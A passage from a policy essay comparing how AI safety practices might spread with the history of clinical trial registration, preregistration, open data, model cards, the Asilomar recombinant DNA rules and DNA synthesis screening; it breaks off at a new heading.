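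Transformer reports that OpenAI and DeepMind tightened those restrictions from around 2022, as they began to turn research into products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked drafts mostly for how they would look rather than for accuracy. This affected which projects people started, since few researchers want to spend months on work they may not be able to publish. One anonymous account is weak evidence about a whole company, but companies have an incentive to restrict such work. A paper on how to find a flaw helps other developers test for it, but it also reveals the flaw to customers and competitors.

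Companies and universities reward different work too. Academics need publications that pass peer review, which takes about three months even at the fastest conferences. Hobbhahn told Transformer that three months in frontier AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Safety researchers outside universities often post results online instead, where colleagues respond within days. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, found that many of these researchers did not want to write conventional papers, some because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

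That habit saves time but makes it harder for outsiders to correct mistakes or contribute methods. Language technology researchers have complained that newcomers to interpretability ignore the academic literature and rediscover existing techniques. Some academics long regarded the safety community as a fringe movement, so they may have missed useful work. This mutual suspicion could keep a practice from spreading even when the papers are free to read.

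### The case for keeping safety work inside companies

Some safety work belongs inside companies even if that slows its spread. Unlike an academic team that waits for public access, staff can test a model while it is still in training and ask the engineers who built it why it behaves strangely. If they find a problem, they can help fix it before anyone outside has used the model, as with the extra safeguards that three developers added in 2025.

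Secrecy can also be reasonable. Publishing sensitive test methods is risky, and giving more outsiders access to a model's weights creates more opportunities to steal them. Companies can limit both risks by keeping the most sensitive work among a few vetted staff.

These are good reasons for companies to do safety work themselves, but weaker reasons for them to be the only ones who check it. A company could let a few vetted outsiders repeat its most important tests, and could publish how it judges results but not the dangerous prompts. Academics would not get everything they want, but methods could spread beyond the company without the most hazardous details.

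Safety staff inside a company also need enough independence to deliver unwelcome results. In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research work under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The merger could help safety researchers influence a model's design from the start, but they might then have to raise objections with the executive responsible for finishing it.

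## What preregistration and open data show about example and requirement

Scientists outside AI have spent decades trying to spread preregistration and open data, two practices that take effort and mostly benefit other people. Researchers who preregister a study publish a dated plan of what they will measure and how they will analyse it before they see their data. Those who practise open data put the data behind a paper where anyone can download and check them. Some fields required these practices and others only encouraged them, which allows a rough comparison between requirement and example.

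Preregistration guards against a simple statistical trap. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers test its effect on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive. The chance that at least one outcome looks like a success is:

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results could therefore report a benefit from a useless drug almost two times in three. Naming one outcome in advance would reduce that chance to 5%. A preregistered plan resembles a frontier safety framework, which also sets out beforehand what a company will test and which results would count as dangerous.

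### The medical editors' rule

*The ICMJE and URM* describes more than thirty years of argument in medical journals about publishing every clinical trial, including those with unwelcome results. A 1997 US law required registration of some trials of treatments for serious conditions, and the government opened an online registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a group of editors from leading journals, announced that its members would stop publishing unregistered trials.

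*Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* reports that trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 had to register before enrolling their first patient, and that trials already under way had until 13 September. Bhatt (2008) recalled in *Registration of clinical trials* that drug companies and researchers resisted at first, fearing that registration would be a burden and stifle competition.

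*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) counted the records on the site before and after the deadline. The total rose 73% in under five months, from 13,153 to 22,714. The table excludes purely observational studies.

| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| US government bodies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
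| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

Public concern about hidden safety problems with drugs such as Vioxx and Paxil may also have encouraged registration, but it does not explain why registrations peaked in the weeks around 13 September. The 1997 law does not explain the rise either, since it required companies to register only trials run under a US application to test a new drug. Trials outside that category made up 4% of companies' records in May and 45% of the records they added by October.

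Much of the jump was a backlog, because researchers had to register every continuing trial by the same date. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found a similar peak in a Japanese registry, followed by about two and a half years with fewer than 40 new trials a month. The share of published randomised trials that had been registered is a better measure of lasting change. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimated that this share rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Researchers could still publish an unregistered trial in a journal that didn't enforce the rule. A study published in 2009 found that 28% of trials in ten top medical journals had not been registered.

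Some sponsors also registered their trials without saying much about them. The ICMJE (2005) warned that its editors would treat blank or uninformative entries as inadequate. In May 2005, 91% of Merck's records described the treatment only vaguely, and by October fewer than 1% did. But companies left the main outcome blank in 24% of the trials they added over the summer. Naming that outcome in advance stops researchers from choosing one later, but the registry made the entry optional. Under the same editorial policy, Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 new trials and Novartis for 8 of 239.

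### What researchers reported after registering

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%).

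All 25 later trials had registered before publication and none of the earlier ones had, so the study cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a few other explanations. For example, about the same share of trials compared the treatment with a placebo in both periods. But they acknowledged that ordinary heart care had improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect, and that the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Their table also shows that 18 of the 25 later trials began before the registry opened in 2000, so those researchers could have registered before analysing their results but not before starting work.

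The best evidence that registration had an effect is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, the share of "successful" trials might have been much the same as before 2000. The editors' rule explains little of this change, since the share began to fall about five years before the rule. The institute that paid for the trials had adopted registration early.

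Researchers can still register one outcome and report another. In one case, they registered sharpness of vision after six months but reported how many patients became short-sighted within three years. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 articles that checked 6,314 studies in total, nearly all of them medical. It estimated that between 29% and 37% had at least one mismatch in a main outcome. Some mismatches are harmless, and some researchers disclosed theirs, so the figure overstates deliberate switching.

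Gatekeepers could catch these changes by comparing each paper with its registration, but reminding them to do so may not be enough. In one trial, medical journals sent peer reviewers information about each study's registration, and this did not reduce mismatches between papers and their registrations.

Reporting of results is another weak point. A US law of 2007 requires many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers the first 4,209 trials due to report under the law's detailed rules. Only 41% reported on time, and 64% had reported at all by September 2019. DeVito and colleagues blamed a lack of enforcement. The odds of complying were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government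 sponsors, and sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few. Some failures may therefore be due more to a lack of administrative staff than to a wish to hide results.

The problem continued after that study. In March 2026 the US drug regulator, the FDA (2026), wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers who appeared to have missed the reporting requirement. By its analysis, no results had been posted for 29.6% of the studies that were very probably covered by the requirement. The letters asked for voluntary compliance, almost two decades after Congress made reporting compulsory.

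The editors' rule had less legal authority than this law but a more immediate penalty, because a researcher who had not registered could lose the chance to publish in a leading journal. By the time results are due, a sponsor has finished its trial and may want nothing more from the registry.

### Psychology without a general rule

Psychologists began to take preregistration seriously around 2011, when repeat experiments failed to reproduce many well-known findings. Enthusiasts built free registries, wrote templates and preregistered their own work. A few journals adopted firm policies on openness, but most had none.

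In *Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology*, Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2024) checked a random sample of 200 articles from 2022. They could open a preregistration for 14 of them, or 7%, with a margin of error from 2.5% to 12%. The figure was 14% in a second sample, from 50 prominent journals, and about 2% in an earlier sample from 2014 to 2017.

Five of the 14 preregistrations were in clinical trial registries, where medical rules may have required them, so even this growth was not necessarily all voluntary. The growth appears to have continued. In German-speaking countries, the share of psychologists' empirical articles that linked to a preregistration rose from 5% in 2020 to 12% in 2023.

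Surveys suggest wider adoption. *Open science practices in five leading journals in the organizational sciences* cites a poll in which about half of the psychologists said they had preregistered hypotheses. But people who favour the practice may be more willing to answer such a poll, and anyone who has preregistered once can truthfully say yes, even if they publish many other papers without a plan. Counting AI companies that have ever tested a model, instead of counting tested releases, has the same problem.

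Even researchers who preregister by choice, rather than because an editor insists, often depart from their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined all 27 studies that earned a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every change and nine disclosed none.

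Larger studies found similar problems. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles and found that more than half of the studies had dropped a planned hypothesis and more than half had added one. Many plans were also too vague to constrain the researchers. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) checked 300 studies and found that plans had not become more detailed over time, nor had researchers followed them more closely. Longer templates did produce more detailed plans.

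*Preregistration in practice* compared preregistered psychology studies with similar studies that weren't preregistered and found just as many positive results in both groups. The preregistered studies had larger samples, and their researchers were more likely to have calculated beforehand how large a sample they needed, but this may be because careful researchers are more likely to preregister. The preregistered studies had also all won a prize or a badge, so they may be better than most preregistered studies.

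In another format, the Registered Report, journal reviewers judge the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal promises to publish whatever they find. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that the first hypothesis succeeded in 44% of psychology's Registered Reports, compared with 96% of ordinary articles. Researchers may choose the format for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap. Review also seems to make plans stricter. *Stage 2 Registered Report* found that peer-reviewed preregistrations left researchers less room to improvise than unreviewed ones written with the same template. Even so, 14 of the 19 published articles that could be checked across both kinds contained undeclared changes.

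### Open data by agreement, advice and order

Genetics has the most famous agreement on open data. In 1996, leaders of the publicly funded effort to sequence the human genome met in Bermuda and agreed to release longer stretches of new sequence within about 24 hours, well before publishing papers on them. Two scientists who pressed for these Bermuda Principles, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had already shared data quickly while sequencing the genome of a small worm. Major funders then made rapid release a condition of their grants.

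The agreement had unusual advantages. A few large centres did most of the work, and they needed one another's data to avoid sequencing the same stretch twice. Many participants also wanted to keep the genome free of patents. Celera, a company that began a rival sequencing effort in 1998, took no money from these funders and did not follow the principles. It used the public project's data while restricting access to its own.

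Most scientists work in smaller and more scattered groups, where journals have more influence than any single agreement. Vines, Andrew and colleagues (2013), in *Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data*, used a natural experiment in ecology and evolution. They looked for the data behind 229 papers from 12 journals with four kinds of data archiving policy. All the papers had used the same genetics program, so every author had a similar table to share.

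The study reported odds, which are easy to misread as probabilities. The last column of the table converts them to probabilities, assuming for illustration that 5% of authors would share their data without any policy.

| Journal policy | Odds of finding the data online, relative to no policy (95% range) | Share online if the starting point were 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends archiving | 3.6 (0.96 to 13.6) | 16% |
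| Requires archiving | 17 (3.7 to 79.6) | 47% |
| Requires archiving and a statement of where the data are | 974 (98 to 9,699) | 98% |

Recommending data archiving had no statistically significant effect. Data were online for only 10 of the 89 papers in journals that encouraged archiving, and the length of the policy hardly mattered. *PLoS One* had a policy of more than 1,000 words and 11% compliance, while a journal with a simple request had 7%.

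Journals with strict rules also tended to be more prestigious, which might explain some of the difference. But in three of them, none of the 27 comparable papers from 2010 had archived data, and sharing rose abruptly once the rule took effect in 2011. The huge figure for the last group should be treated with more caution because it comes from only two journals, and Vines worked in the editorial office of one of them, *Molecular Ecology*. Its staff may have checked more carefully. That would still support requirements, but the benefit would come from the checking as much as from the written statement.

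Authors can also satisfy a strict policy with poorly archived data. In *Public Data Archiving in Ecology and Evolution*, Roche, Kruuk and colleagues (2015) examined 100 datasets from journals with strong archiving requirements. They found that 56% were incomplete and 64% were archived in a way that made some or all of the data impossible to reuse.

### Promises to share on request

In March 2014 *PLOS ONE* began requiring authors to share the data behind their papers and to include a statement saying where the data were. These statements soon became routine. But *Data sharing in PLOS ONE* (Federer, Belter and colleagues, 2018) analysed 47,593 papers and found that only about 20% of the statements pointed to a public repository, the journal's preferred method.

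Medical editors later adopted a weaker rule for clinical trials, which required papers to include a statement about data sharing but did not require them to share the data. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compared 65 trials from before the rule with 65 from after it. The number with a statement rose from none to 11. The researchers then tried to get the data and succeeded for two trials in each group.

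Many papers state that their data are "available on request". Mirko Gabelica and colleagues (2022) tested this by contacting researchers who had promised to share data in 1,792 papers. *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* reports that 93.1% refused or did not reply, and 6.9% sent usable data. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* describes a smaller test, in which six of 38 authors sent data.

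Vines and colleagues did much better, obtaining 59% of the datasets they requested in an average of eight days. They asked about recent papers in their own field, and the data did not describe human patients. Medical researchers may have good privacy reasons to refuse, but those don't explain why they had offered to share. When an AI company promises to give outside researchers access "where appropriate", the number of researchers who received access would be more informative than the promise.

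### Badges

In January 2014, *Psychological Science* began to reward openness without requiring it, by putting badges on articles whose authors had shared their data, materials or plans. Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues (2016) studied the effect in *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices*. According to *What incentives increase data sharing in health and medical research?*, the share of articles reporting open data rose from 1.5% in the first half of 2012 to 39.4% in the first half of 2015. Similar journals without badges showed no such rise.

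Reputation may not fully explain this result, because the journal introduced other reforms at the same time, including a requirement to disclose more about methods. Researchers who already favoured openness may also have started sending it more of their work.

Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020), in *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?*, ran a randomised trial to remove these complications. They emailed authors whose papers were under review at a medical journal and offered a badge for open data to a randomly chosen half. Authors shared data for two of the 57 papers in the badge group and two of the 54 in the comparison group.

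The trial was too small to exclude a modest benefit. But if badges had raised sharing to 39%, about 22 papers in the badge group would have had shared data. Both results could be right. Psychologists were in the middle of a public argument about reliability, so by displaying a badge they showed colleagues which side they were on. Medical authors may have seen the badge as an unfamiliar symbol that few colleagues would notice, and many had patient data they could not easily release. The effect in psychology also had limits, since Rowhani-Farid and colleagues cite a study in which the growth stopped in 2016.

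A badge did not guarantee that the data were good enough to check a result. *Incentivising research data sharing* describes an attempt to reproduce the numbers in 25 articles with open-data badges. The researchers succeeded for nine articles without help and for six more with help from the authors, but could not fully reproduce the other ten.

### Whether colleagues pass on openness

If practices spread through close working ties, scientists should be more likely to share data when their supervisors or co-authors do. Few studies have tested this directly. Most count practices by journal, field or year, which is useful for studying rules but reveals little about personal influence.

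Tamarinde Haven and colleagues (2023) matched 211 doctoral candidates at Dutch university medical centres with their supervisors. Candidates whose supervisors had shared data had about 2.2 times the odds of sharing their own, or 4.6 times after the researchers removed papers that their software had wrongly counted as sharing data. Supervisors may teach openness by example, but candidates also work in their supervisors' fields, where data may be easier or harder to share. Some candidates may also have chosen supervisors whose habits they already liked.

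Heather Piwowar (2011) found a related pattern in 11,603 papers on gene activity. Authors were more likely to share data if they had shared or reused data before, or if the journal had a strong data-sharing policy. Experience and requirement both seem to matter, but neither study followed a practice from one person to the next. A better test would track researchers who moved to a new department for reasons unrelated to the practice, like the testers who change employers because of a layoff.

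### Checklists and impact statements in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so conference organisers can set conditions for publication much as journal editors do. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, required authors to complete a checklist about whether others could reproduce their results. It also asked for the code behind accepted papers but did not require it. Joelle Pineau and colleagues, who ran the programme, reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019.

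That is a large increase for a policy that did not require authors to share code. However, sharing code was already becoming more common, and it helps authors by making their methods easier to use and cite. The checklist may have prompted many people who already half intended to share their code.

In 2020 NeurIPS also required each paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. Authors could write that the requirement did not apply to their work. The following year the organisers dropped the statement and put a question about negative social effects into a longer checklist. By 2024 they rejected papers without review if the checklist was missing, but authors could answer "no" to a question if they gave a reason.

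This approach gets an answer from every author while leaving the research to their judgement. It suits a conference with thousands of papers on very different subjects, many of them far removed from any application. But an author can comply fully without changing anything, as with a data statement that says the data are unavailable. An impact statement also comes late, when the research is finished and the author wants to publish it.

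### How model cards spread

Model cards are the closest thing in machine learning to a practice that spread by example. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed them in a 2019 paper as short documents explaining what a model is for, how well it works for different groups of people and where it should not be used. No law or major journal required one at the time.

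Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, did much to spread the idea of model cards. It published guidance and training materials, and *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) notes that the site displayed each model's "README" file, the usual introductory text for software, under the label "Model Card". A developer who had never heard of the proposal could therefore appear to have adopted it. A website's default settings can spread the name of a practice faster than persuasion or rules can, but the number of cards is then weak evidence of what developers know or do.

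*What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards. Most of the heavily downloaded models had one, but the cards varied greatly in how informative they were. Developers filled in the training section most consistently. They most often neglected the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, the last two of which would reveal a model's faults.

A smaller and newer study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), found a similar imbalance in 100 cards. More than 90% described the model's design and the computing power it needed, while about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses. Only about 20% discussed interpretability, or how people might understand the model's workings. Unlike the larger study, it found evaluation measures in over 90% of cards, perhaps because the two studies chose and read their cards differently.

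Developers may gain users by writing model cards. In the larger study, researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads tended to rise afterwards. The link was only moderate, and a popular model's downloads can change for many other reasons. If the effect is real, developers have a reason to write cards that attract users, but a much weaker reason to list faults that might put users off.

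### When example was enough

Voluntary adoption went furthest when a practice took little effort and helped the adopter, as with sharing code or writing a basic model card. It also did well when colleagues could see who had adopted the practice and cared about it, as some psychologists did about badges. Neither condition ensured that people did the more demanding parts well. Publishing a safety framework meets both conditions for an AI company that wants to look responsible, but delaying a profitable model because of a bad test result meets neither.

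Enthusiasts also succeeded by persuading a gatekeeper. Before funders required rapid sharing, the worm geneticists had shown that it worked, and the medical registry had run for five years before editors made registration a condition of publication. In such cases, early adopters gave rule-makers a tested practice to impose, and the rule extended it to people who would not have volunteered. The gatekeepers still had to check compliance, as the missing trial results show. The new AI laws could have the same weakness, because they also rely heavily on companies to report on themselves.

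Gatekeepers have less leverage over AI companies than journals have over academics. An academic who cannot publish has little to show for years of work, but a company can sell a model without publishing a paper. A leading journal can also reject an unregistered trial and publish a different trial instead. A government that bars a leading model from its market deprives its own citizens and businesses of it, so its threat to do so is less believable.

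Medical journals also found it easier to act together. They compete for important trials, and a single strict journal might have lost some to its rivals. The editors announced the rule jointly, which made it harder for researchers to avoid. Only a few companies build frontier models, which might make a joint commitment easier to arrange, but each stands to gain far more than a journal does by breaking it. Compliance is also a smaller burden in medicine. Registering a trial takes some paperwork and may expose a disappointing result, whereas delaying a launch can do a company far more harm.

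Outsiders can also check scientists more easily than they can check AI companies. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the earlier versions of each entry, so anyone can compare the original plan with the published paper, and researchers discovered outcome switching this way. Outsiders can compare successive versions of a company's safety framework too, but they usually cannot see the tests, some of which would be hazardous to publish in full.

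## What biosafety shows about spreading and keeping a safety rule

Biosafety rules are closer to AI safety practices than preregistration and open data are, because they protect people from the research itself rather than from misleading findings. Biologists have sometimes had to write these rules before anyone knew how large the danger was. The best-known case is recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. Within two years of a public warning in July 1974, researchers had paused the most worrying experiments and agreed on precautions, and the US government had made precautions a condition of its research grants.

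### A pause among colleagues

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, phoned Berg to object. No rule required Berg to postpone the experiment, but he did so after consulting other scientists, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* by Fredrickson (1991), a later director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

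The warning spread through personal contacts, but it came from outside Berg's own speciality. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, explains that most early gene-splicers had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and knew little about how to avoid infecting themselves. Microbiologists saw the hazard sooner, and gene-splicers with fewer contacts outside their field might have missed it for longer.

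Personal contact did less to settle a dispute over dangerous samples. Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients acknowledged the hazards and took precautions. James Watson, who had co-discovered DNA's structure and ran a leading laboratory, listed ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. NIH later backed Lewis by requiring recipients to sign an agreement, but several did not comply with it.

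At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that made gene-splicing much easier, and participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy turned to Berg, who met a handful of colleagues for one day. Their letter of July 1974 asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that spliced in DNA from animal viruses.

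*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study written to inform work on AI risk, reports that everyone observed the pause. The people who called for it were giving up their own experiments, and the historian Sheldon Krimsky wrote that the list of signatories "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology". Roy Curtiss, a geneticist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop his own work. Anyone tempted to continue had probably heard from several respected people who had stopped, the kind of encouragement complex contagion requires.

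Funders and suppliers also helped the pause hold. Britain's Medical Research Council, which funded much of the country's molecular biology, effectively banned the experiments. One company that sold the cutting enzymes enclosed a notice telling customers not to use them for these experiments. The pause also lasted only about seven months, so it delayed scientists' work without ending their careers.

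### Precautions matched to risk

In February 1975, 153 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how work could resume. They included 133 molecular biologists, 50 of them from outside the United States, as well as 16 journalists and four lawyers. Berg drew up the final guest list.

Some scientists feared that calling any experiment hazardous would turn the pause into a permanent ban. Others feared that governments would impose a ban if scientists seemed careless. Berg recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and applying stricter precautions to riskier ones. People who disagreed about whether gene-splicing was safe could then discuss particular experiments. Peterson lists the four levels in the conference's final statement:

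| Level of containment | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | As above, plus restricted access and safety cabinets for work that could release droplets |
| Moderate | Using DNA from monkeys or other primates | As above, plus gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, and host organisms modified to multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
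| High | Some work with highly dangerous germs | As above, plus airlocks, showers, treated exhaust air and rigorously tested hosts |

The participants agreed that nobody should yet attempt a few experiments, even in the best facilities available.

Sydney Brenner, a biologist who worked in Britain, championed the use of weakened hosts, meaning bacteria and viruses that could not survive if they escaped. This made safety depend less on each worker's habits. A laboratory could order a weakened strain without knowing how to create one, much as a company can run testing software that someone else wrote.

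On the third evening, lawyers explained that scientists might be liable for injuries and that the Labor Department might regulate their laboratories. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to show they could finish what they had begun. The next day Berg called for a show of hands on the organisers' statement, and only four or five people opposed it, including Watson, who had signed the call for a pause. A day later, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

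### A funder's rule and its limits

Scientists had arranged the pause themselves, but the precautions lasted because of their funder, NIH. It had no legal power to regulate anyone, but it could take away a scientist's grant. In 1975 its committee drafted rules that many scientists thought weaker than the Asilomar agreement, and 48 biologists signed a protest. The committee tightened the draft, and NIH issued its Guidelines in June 1976.

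At first the Guidelines bound only research that NIH supported, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), but other federal agencies soon agreed to apply them to research they funded. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, reported in 1981 that if a university took NIH money for gene-splicing, all its gene-splicing projects had to comply, whoever paid for them. One careless laboratory could therefore endanger the grants of other laboratories at the same university, which gave them a reason to watch it.

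Most supervision was local. Each institution set up a biosafety committee of at least five people, a fifth of them from outside, to approve and review projects. Members could not judge projects they took part in or had a financial interest in. In 1980, NIH employed only six people full-time to administer the system, while more than 1,000 people around the country spent some of their time on it.

How well laboratories complied is uncertain. The Office of Technology Assessment knew of three violations, none of which had threatened anyone's health, but acknowledged that others might have gone undetected. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 found sloppy procedures and wrote that among young researchers "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". In a later case, an investigator's graduate students seem to have been the first to raise questions.

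Expert review did catch at least one serious omission. A scientist applied to use DNA from a species without mentioning that the species could make a powerful nerve poison. A member of NIH's national committee happened to know the species, and the committee rejected the application.

Cities also added their own rules. On the day NIH issued its Guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The city instead appointed a review board of mostly ordinary residents and, after long hearings, adopted an ordinance in 1977 that required extra containment and health monitoring. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* credits these policies with helping to make Cambridge a global centre of biotechnology. Having two famous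 universities surely mattered more, but the rules did not drive the industry away.

### Private companies and other countries

Companies that took no NIH money could ignore the Guidelines without penalty. In 1979 NIH's advisory committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support making them compulsory for everyone. Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible, chose a voluntary scheme. Companies could ask NIH to review their projects and could withhold details as trade secrets. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because companies gained a stamp of approval from a body with no authority over them.

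The Office of Technology Assessment nevertheless found no evidence that companies were breaking the rules, but this is weak evidence that they complied, because hardly anyone inspected their laboratories. Companies did have several reasons to follow the rules. If someone had sued after an accident, a court would probably have treated the Guidelines as the standard of reasonable care. Companies also wanted to avoid new legislation, and drug makers already took similar precautions to keep their products pure. Peterson adds that Califano told the drug regulator, the FDA, to announce that it would approve gene-spliced products only if their developers had followed the Guidelines.

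Britain gave its Health and Safety Commission legal power to enforce precautions in industrial, government and university laboratories, and an advisory group that included trade-union representatives judged the hazards of each experiment. Australia adopted guidelines like the American ones. Rules elsewhere in Western Europe varied so much that people told stories of researchers moving their experiments to more permissive countries. Most governments there later converged on the British standards. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar but adopted no explicit rules. The Asilomar conference could spread the ideas to a dozen countries at once, but each country needed its own funder or regulator to make researchers follow them.

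### Why the rules became looser

NIH relaxed the Guidelines in 1978 and again in 1980. By then, scientists could do about 85% of permitted experiments at the lowest levels of containment. About 97% no longer needed federal registration or review, whereas in 1976 every project had needed approval from both a local committee and an NIH office.

One explanation is that scientists had learned more. Those who reviewed the evidence at workshops in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the worst fears were unrealistic, and work under the Guidelines had gone ahead without any known escape. NIH had always intended to revise the rules as evidence came in, which probably made them easier for sceptics to accept.

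The other explanation is competition. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, traces the rise and fall of controls in the United States and Britain. In her earlier book, *Molecular Politics*, she argued that scientific uncertainty persisted while the biotechnology industry pressed for freedom to operate. Two European groups got about a year's head start on the commercially valuable work of cloning the hepatitis B virus while American rules prohibited it.

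Barkett and colleagues' test for AI companies is whether changes follow new safety information or competitive events. The result here would be mixed, because both came at about the same time. The lack of disasters since then supports the decision to relax the rules, but it doesn't show whether officials would have waited for the evidence if no industry had been pressing them.

### Who chose the questions

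Critics have long objected that the scientists kept control by discussing only the risks they understood best. One critic, quoted in Time's *DOOMSDAY*, compared them to arsonists who had set up a fire brigade.

The organisers had kept military uses and human genetic engineering off the agenda. Susan Wright, quoted in Wain-Hobson's *Spineless. Again*, says they had to exclude "the most fundamental questions" because the meeting was meant to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls.

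The guest list is further evidence of this. The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a geneticist who belonged to the activist group Science for the People, but he could not come, and they turned down the junior colleague he suggested instead. Krimsky recorded that Berg believed he had invited Jonathan King, another outspoken biologist, but King said he had never received an invitation. Science for the People sent an open letter asking for public participation, but the conference did not formally discuss it.

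*CRISPR Democracy*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that such narrowing limits which forms of control a society considers. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, take a more favorable view, presenting the first NIH Guidelines as proof that scientists can regulate themselves. That overstates what scientists did alone, since a funder enforced the rules and legislation was a threat throughout the debate.

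A narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in three and a half days, but it left other problems unaddressed. The Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to build weapons with the new techniques at about the time its scientists attended, and rules about airlocks and gloves could not prevent that. The genetic engineering of people, which the organisers had also set aside, became an issue again four decades later.

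### Screening orders for DNA

Instead of extracting DNA from living things, biologists can send a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it to them. In 2006 a journalist at the Guardian had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a home address in London. Screening is meant to prevent more dangerous purchases. The company compares each order with the sequences of known germs and toxins and, if it finds a match, checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA.

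Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol before any government required one. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. That is high coverage for a voluntary practice that costs companies money and can lose them sales. A few companies dominated the market, they faced the same danger to their reputations, and the US government was preparing its own guidance, which it published in 2010.

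But screening 80% of capacity provides less than 80% of the protection, because someone who wants to build a dangerous virus can look for a supplier that does not screen. Such a supplier can charge less, since it does not pay experts to examine suspicious orders. Customers could also bypass the companies by using desktop machines to make DNA in their own laboratories.

With the FBI's knowledge, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt at MIT ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 DNA suppliers, and 36 sent them. Selling the fragments was legal, and a real attacker would have needed skill to assemble them, but the test showed that having a screening policy is far from enough to stop a determined customer.

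AI has created another gap. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software failed to recognise many of them. Before publishing, the team worked privately with the software's developers to improve it, and the updated software caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences judged most likely to work. A small group of specialists could spread the fix quickly because most suppliers rely on a few screening tools.

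Governments have been slower to act. A 2024 US framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, a grant condition like those of 1976. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding duties as part of a Biotech Act, which needed approval from the European Parliament and member states. Grant conditions wouldn't apply to customers who don't depend on grants, so only a law covering suppliers could close the gap the consortium leaves.

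### A French laboratory in Wuhan

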